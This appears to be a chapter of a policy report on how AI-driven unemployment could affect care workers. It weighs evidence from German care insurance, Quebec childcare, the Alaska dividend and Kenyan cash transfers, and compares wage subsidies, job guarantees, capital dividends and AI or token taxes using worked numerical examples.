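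Shortages can force governments and employers to pay more. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, childcare vacancies outside Quebec more than doubled in the year after Canada announced a national programme in 2021, then eased as wages rose. Employers in many industries were hiring at the time, so the programme wasn't the only cause. If AI left many people looking for work, governments could fill care jobs without raising pay, and carers would depend more on unions, minimum wages or a deliberate policy like Quebec's to get higher wages.

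### What happened to the quality of care

After the reform, German nursing homes hired people with less education and work experience, on average, than earlier recruits. This doesn't seem to have harmed residents. Where insurance coverage grew by about 9 percentage points more, death rates among people aged 75 and over fell by about 0.9 per cent in the first years. The improvement later faded, but death rates didn't get worse. Mortality is a crude measure of care quality, since poor care can make someone's life miserable without shortening it.

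Quebec's results are more worrying, even though the province required more of its childcare staff to have qualifications. Compared with children in the rest of Canada, young children in Quebec's two-parent families became more aggressive and were ill more often, according to their parents. Baker and colleagues couldn't rule out that the children were just going through a short period of adjustment. But in *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* (2019), they found that the behavioural effects lasted into school age, and that children with more access to the programme later had worse health, lower life satisfaction and higher crime rates.

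These studies show that a policy can create care jobs without benefiting the people who receive the care. They don't show that the staff were bad at their jobs, because they measure the effect of the whole programme, including the change from care by parents or relatives.

### Queues and cost

Quebec couldn't create subsidised childcare places fast enough, and media reports put the queue at up to 35,000 children. The true number is uncertain because some families were on several lists and some children already had one of these places elsewhere. A queue is bad for parents but makes childcare jobs more secure, since a nursery can fill a place when a family leaves.

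The net cost of childcare subsidies to the government looks lower over a mother's whole career than over a few years. In 2005 Baker and colleagues found that extra taxes from mothers who went out to work fell far short of the cost of the subsidies. In *Investing in Mothers?* (2026), they estimate that the government may eventually recover between 75 and 117 per cent of the upfront cost. Mothers kept working after their children had left childcare, earned higher hourly wages and claimed fewer benefits.

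Hackmann and colleagues similarly estimate that the German reform paid for itself through higher tax revenue and social contributions, and lower spending on unemployment benefits. In Germany, taxes and contributions took more than 60 per cent of employers' labour costs.

Both estimates depend on people earning taxable wages. If AI halved the financial gains from Quebec's programme, the government would recover only about 38 to 59 per cent of its cost. The German result may hold up better in a slump, because giving a care job to someone who would otherwise be unemployed saves the government money even if the job pays little.

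Even a programme that eventually pays for itself needs funding until then. Cleveland (2026) reports that most Canadian provinces and territories consider the federal government's $8 billion a year too little to keep the national childcare programme going for the next five years. Some are talking about leaving the programme.

### Pressure to automate public care

If a government that is short of money replaces carers with machines, its deficit gets slightly worse in Bastani and colleagues' model, provided that public services match demand. When machines take over another 5 per cent of market tasks, the deficit rises by 0.83 points if public services don't automate at all, and by 0.92 points if they automate just as fast. Automation makes each service cheaper to provide, but the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed less, and people want more services as the economy grows.

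Automation saves money if the amount of care is fixed. The deficit falls by 1.29 points if public services don't automate and by 1.78 points if they automate as fast as the market. The equations imply that public-service employment falls by less than 1 per cent in the first case and by about 8 per cent in the second. Care workers are therefore most at risk when a government freezes the amount of care it provides and then looks for cheaper ways to provide it.

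AI that assists staff, such as by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis, reduces the deficit whether the amount of services changes with demand or stays fixed. But if the amount of care stays fixed, fewer staff are needed as they become more productive. For now, governments may have less opportunity to automate care than firms have to automate other work. Bastani and colleagues cite Swedish research that found AI had less potential to improve efficiency in welfare services than in other industries, though the difference shrank from 2013 to 2022.

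## Cash transfers, capital dividends, wage subsidies and public jobs

Governments can also support care workers without paying for care itself. They can give households money to spend as they like, top up wages, or create jobs for people who can't find work. Workers could end up with the same total income under each policy, but pay for care work and the number of care jobs could be very different.

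### Where the owners' money goes

In the earlier example of two groups of customers, machines make goods worth 100, owners receive all the income from those goods, and every worker provides human services. Workers spend 30 per cent of their income on human services and owners spend 5 per cent, so the wage bill, W, is 7.1. Suppose the government takes 30 per cent of the owners' income. The owners then have 70 left and spend 3.5 of it on human services.

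If workers receive the 30 as cash, they spend 30 per cent of it on one another's services, just as they do with their wages:

W = 0.30 × (W + 30) + 3.5, so W = 12.5 ÷ 0.70 = 17.9

If the government spends the 30 on human services instead, all of it becomes wages:

W = 0.30 × W + 3.5 + 30, so W = 33.5 ÷ 0.70 = 47.9

A wage subsidy of 30 also produces a wage bill of 47.9. Customers pay 17.9 of it and the government adds the rest.

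| | No tax | Cash payments | Wage subsidy | Government buys services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | 7.1 | 17.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Workers' income including cash | 7.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Labour share | 7% | 15% | 32% | 32% |
| Hours of service that owners buy | 70% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Hours that workers buy | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Hours that the government buys | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |

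Workers can afford the same amount of goods under cash payments, direct purchases and wage subsidies, but with cash payments most of their income no longer comes from work. Direct purchases make human services a much larger part of the economy, but officials decide who gets most of the hours. They could send carers to old people who have no money, or pay for services that few people want. A wage subsidy leaves that choice to customers.

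Public jobs support care employment only if they are care jobs. If the government used the 30 to hire people to plant trees, total wages would again be 47.9. But if all jobs paid the same, only 37 per cent of workers would remain in human services, because customers would still spend 17.9 on those services.

These results assume that people work the same hours whatever they receive and that wages adjust until everyone has a job. They also assume that the tax does not change the output of goods or the share of income each group spends on human services. Finally, they assume that everyone can work. In a real economy, cash would reach retired and disabled people whom a wage subsidy would miss.

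### Cash or shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income pays everyone cash and leaves capital with its existing owners. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, can pay everyone a dividend and vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares.

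In the two-group example, a public fund that owned 30 per cent of the machines and paid out its income would produce the same wage bill of 17.9 as the tax and cash payment. The payments would not need an annual tax, but the government would have to buy the stake first. If machines that earn 100 a year are worth 2,000, a 30 per cent stake costs 600. A levy of 10 a year, with all dividends reinvested at 5 per cent, would take about 28 years to pay for it.

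In the interview with Patel, Imas similarly says that universal basic capital won't produce returns in time for someone who loses a job in six months. Choosing which shares to give people is also hard, because today's AI companies could fail while a little-known robotics firm captures the profits.

Imas thinks a negative income tax could help sooner. It tops up low incomes, and the payment shrinks gradually as people earn more. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, a person with no earnings gets $20,000, and a nursery worker who earns $24,000 gets another $8,000. The money goes mainly to households that would spend it, but taking the $24,000 nursery job raises the worker's income by only $12,000.

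AI companies are also developing policy plans. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for Google DeepMind's institute in *Economic Policy for AGI*, considering people's welfare and political power, feasibility, and whether each policy would work in different scenarios. A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 policies and favours a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. A system of AI agents did the assessment, so the result is closer to structured opinion than to evidence of what the policies would do. Anthropic matches nine categories of policy ideas to milder and more severe scenarios without endorsing a single plan.

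### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, nearly everyone in Alaska, including children, has received an annual dividend from a state fund built with oil money. The average household gets about $3,900 a year. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska up to 2014 with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the payments began.

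They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, and married women seem to account for much of the increase.

Studies of lottery winners suggest that this much extra income should have reduced the employment rate by 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think the reduction didn't appear because people spent the dividend locally, which created jobs. They estimate the size of that effect as:

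rise in employment rate = 0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 × ($1,495 ÷ $100,000) = 1.0 percentage point

Here residents spend half of an average dividend of $1,495 per person, 69 per cent of that spending stays local, and every $100,000 of spending creates 1.9 jobs. The one-half share is rough because it comes from doubling an estimate that left out durable goods such as cars.

Employment held steady in industries that serve local customers and fell in those that sell elsewhere, which fits this explanation. But the other states matched Alaska poorly on these measures, and the local industries include construction, so the result is weak evidence about nurseries. Government spending on education may also have fallen after the dividend began, though the evidence is again weak. If it did, some teachers may have lost their jobs because of the dividend.

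The dividend is also much too small to show what a full basic income would do. It was worth about 7 per cent of Alaskans' labour income, while the cash in the two-group example is worth 168 per cent of wages. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, proposed $1,000 a month. Paying that to every American adult would cost about $3 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of GDP.

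People might well work less if most of their income no longer depended on a job. If workers in the example cut their hours by a fifth, the wage bill would stay at 17.9, because customers would still spend the same share of their income on human services, so hourly pay would rise by a quarter. Care workers would earn the same for fewer hours, but customers would get a fifth less care.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

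A Kenyan experiment involved far more money relative to the local economy. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off payments of about $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly to more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen villages. At their peak, the payments amounted to over 15 per cent of those villages' annual GDP.

The recipients did not work less. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar paid out added about $2.50 to the local economy.

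Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, perhaps because businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming served fewer than two customers an hour, so its owner could often serve more without hiring anyone. A nursery already at its legal limit of children per staff member can't take more without hiring. The extra sales were also concentrated in shops and manufacturing, so the experiment doesn't show that people with more cash buy more care.

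The money came from donors outside the area, which makes the results look better than those of a national scheme would, because a government has to take the money from someone. With the MPCs from the earlier example of office workers and owners, moving $100 from owners to workers adds only $50 to spending in the first round, while a gift of $100 to workers from abroad adds $90.

When care workers are scarce, extra spending raises prices more than it increases the amount of care. Suppose customers want 10 per cent more care workers at current pay and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. If the elasticity of supply is 1, the earlier formula for crowding implies that pay and employment both rise by 6.7 per cent. For nurses, who take years to train, the elasticity of supply might be only 0.2, so pay would rise by 14 per cent and employment by 3 per cent. Large layoffs would ease a shortage of nursery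 assistants much sooner than a shortage of nurses.

### Wage subsidies

Workers in the two-group example keep the whole wage subsidy because their hours are fixed. When a subsidy attracts more people into care, employers can offer lower pay and still fill their posts. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 1, a subsidy worth 10 per cent of pay raises workers' income by 3.3 per cent, cuts employers' costs by 6.7 per cent and creates 3.3 per cent more jobs. Employers that compete for customers would pass on much of their saving as lower fees.

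The United States has long topped up the income of people in low-paid work through the Earned Income Tax Credit. According to research that Jones and Marinescu review, the credit draws many people into jobs and has little effect on the hours of those already working, which makes it attractive to anyone who worries about work incentives. But the studies come from an economy in which employers had jobs to fill. If families can't afford care, attracting more applicants for care jobs will mostly push down the wages employers offer.

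Wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference when they move to a lower-paid job, has shown promising results for people changing jobs, according to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. A clerk who leaves a $60,000 job to earn $36,000 as a care assistant might get half of the $24,000 difference for a few years. That makes the move easier, but it also increases competition for existing care workers, who receive nothing. A subsidy for all workers, like the one Fornaro and Wolf propose, would avoid favouring newcomers.

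### Full employment or an AI dividend

Many American politicians now support an "AI dividend", often cash from a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that they should aim for full employment instead. Gene Sperling was an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden and is setting up a research centre on AI and jobs at Georgetown University, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

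Sperling agrees that if AI makes a few people enormously rich, the government should share the gains, but he objects to doing so through equal payments to everyone. He thinks such payments neglect the purpose and social contact that people get from work, and that workers need full employment to win higher wages. He also expects the payments to use up money that could create jobs, and says their supporters overlook how much useful care work there is to do.

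In the two-group example, cash raises the wage bill much less than spending on services does. If a government split the money equally between cash and services, the wage bill would be 32.9 and workers would receive another 15 in cash.

Sperling's argument about bargaining power matters even more for care workers. In Baumol's model, competition for staff raises care pay. If AI ends that competition, a guaranteed public job could restore it. If the government offered anyone a job at $20 an hour, a care home that paid $16 would have to match the offer or lose staff. The home might have to raise its fees, so some families would need help paying them.

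Sperling points to the New Deal of the 1930s as evidence for public jobs. Unemployment reached 24.9 per cent in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt's aides advised him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost far less than housing, feeding and supervising them in work programmes, but he chose jobs. Sperling cites research showing that participants in one programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives.

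Those gains are impressive, but the participants later entered a wartime and post-war economy that was short of workers. Public jobs might have to last much longer if AI permanently reduced demand for labour. The corps also worked mainly on forests and parks, where a reluctant recruit could do little harm. Frail people depend on their carers' patience, so a job guarantee in care would need training and a way to turn down unsuitable applicants. Germany's expansion of long-term care insurance is better evidence that public money can move unemployed people into care.

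Sperling also wants governments to recognise unpaid care as work that deserves tax relief or pay. That would help many families, but it could reduce demand for hired carers by making it easier for relatives to stay at home.

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) is less worried about people being out of work. He argues that governments already have solutions to economic insecurity, and that more productive technology makes them easier to carry out. Welfare states support children, pensioners and other people without jobs, and many provide free education and health care as well as cash. Bruenig's approach could therefore employ many teachers and nurses, even though it doesn't aim for full employment.

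Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, gives unions much of the credit for the years from 1947 to 1973, when American productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year and most people's wages rose quickly. Roughly a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s. But those unions negotiated with employers who had plenty of customers and needed the workers. Nursery staff may be just as hard to replace, but a union can't win much from a nursery whose customers have lost their salaries.

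### Taxes as wages shrink

Taxes on wages can't pay for these policies if AI reduces wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that the main tax burden will have to move away from labour. They also want governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as capital. A tax on a family's AI tutor, for example, doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on a drug company's AI research system might.

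*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) finds that taxes on consumption may become a main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. These taxes don't fall on the income that owners reinvest, which answers part of the objection that taxing capital slows growth. But they raise little from owners who consume little. If owners in the two-group example budgeted 40 for consumption and reinvested 60, the government would have to take three-quarters of that 40 to raise 30 from them. A consumption tax would also make human services more expensive unless the government exempted them.

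At a later stage, AI systems might use so much of what the economy produces that human consumption becomes too small a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing autonomous AI systems at that point to harvesting a natural resource. Taxing more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value future income relative to present income.

The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) advises governments not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. It recommends that they instead spread AI through the economy and help workers train for new jobs, partly because it expects that growth can keep tax revenue up even as labour's share of income declines. But stable revenue wouldn't cover the growing cost of care for an ageing population, let alone payments to displaced workers.

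Several American proposals would tax the use of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists the investor Mark Cuban's suggestion of a charge per token, the unit of text AI companies bill by. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wants a token tax to finance a fund for workers. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposes a 10 per cent surcharge reserved for people who lose their jobs, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue. On $100 billion of sales, Amodei's levy would raise about $9 a year for each American.

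A fixed charge per token could soon far exceed the price of the tokens. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 charge adds 10 per cent. Critics say prices fall roughly 200-fold each year, and after one such fall the same charge would be 20 times the price. A percentage surcharge avoids this problem. Critics also warn that taxing American providers would send customers abroad, but *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends a surcharge at the point of sale, which could apply to foreign models too.

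Countries that import AI have more trouble taxing its profits. Wossnig simulates an economy like Britain's in which a foreign AI company collects licence fees worth 13 per cent of national output. Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing from these fees because the local business deducts them as a cost. A 15 per cent tax on income from robots raises 1.5 per cent of output, while a 10 per cent levy on AI revenue raises 3.7 per cent. The levy's revenue equals about a fifth of what public services cost in Bastani and colleagues' model of the European Union. Wossnig assumes the size of the licence fees, so the ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts.

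An automation tax like the one in *The AI Layoff Trap* could keep some parents in office jobs and their children in nursery, but it raises less money the more layoffs it prevents.

### Investment and capital flight

Owners might respond to higher taxes by investing less. In the two-group example, the output of goods would have to fall by 85 per cent before workers were worse off with the tax and cash payments than with neither. If the tax reduced annual growth by 2 percentage points, workers would still be better off for nearly a century. In an economy that AI was expanding very rapidly, a tax that reduced annual growth by 10 points would leave them worse off after about 20 years.

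Owners could also hide their wealth or move it abroad. With a return of 5 per cent, a 30 per cent tax on capital income costs them as much as a 1.5 per cent annual tax on wealth. Wossnig uses estimates from existing wealth taxes, which imply that avoidance and moves abroad would cost the government about 4 per cent of the revenue from a tax of that size. But these estimates describe rich individuals, and an AI company can move ownership of its models abroad more easily than most people can move their families.

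In the interview with Patel, Trammell recommends deciding which tax to use separately from deciding what people receive. A government could raise money from a broad tax and use it to buy AI shares for everyone at market prices. Investors would then have less reason to fear that the state would seize their company if it succeeded.

### How long the support would last

A future government could cancel cash payments. Imas worries that people who can no longer earn a living would depend on whoever held power for their basic needs. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be exaggerated, since nearly every rich country already makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly. But most workers who pay for pensions expect to receive a pension themselves, and owners of machines wouldn't have the same reason to support a basic income.

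Shares that people own are harder for a government to take back, although some people would sell theirs and have nothing left. Trammell and Ho even consider giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can stop production by striking.

Public care jobs would give carers some of that power without any switches. Roosevelt believed taxpayers would support his programmes for longer if recipients worked for the money. Parents and patients would also have reason to defend a service they used. If a government cut their pay, carers could strike, and nurseries and care homes would struggle to stay open as long as no machine could do the work.
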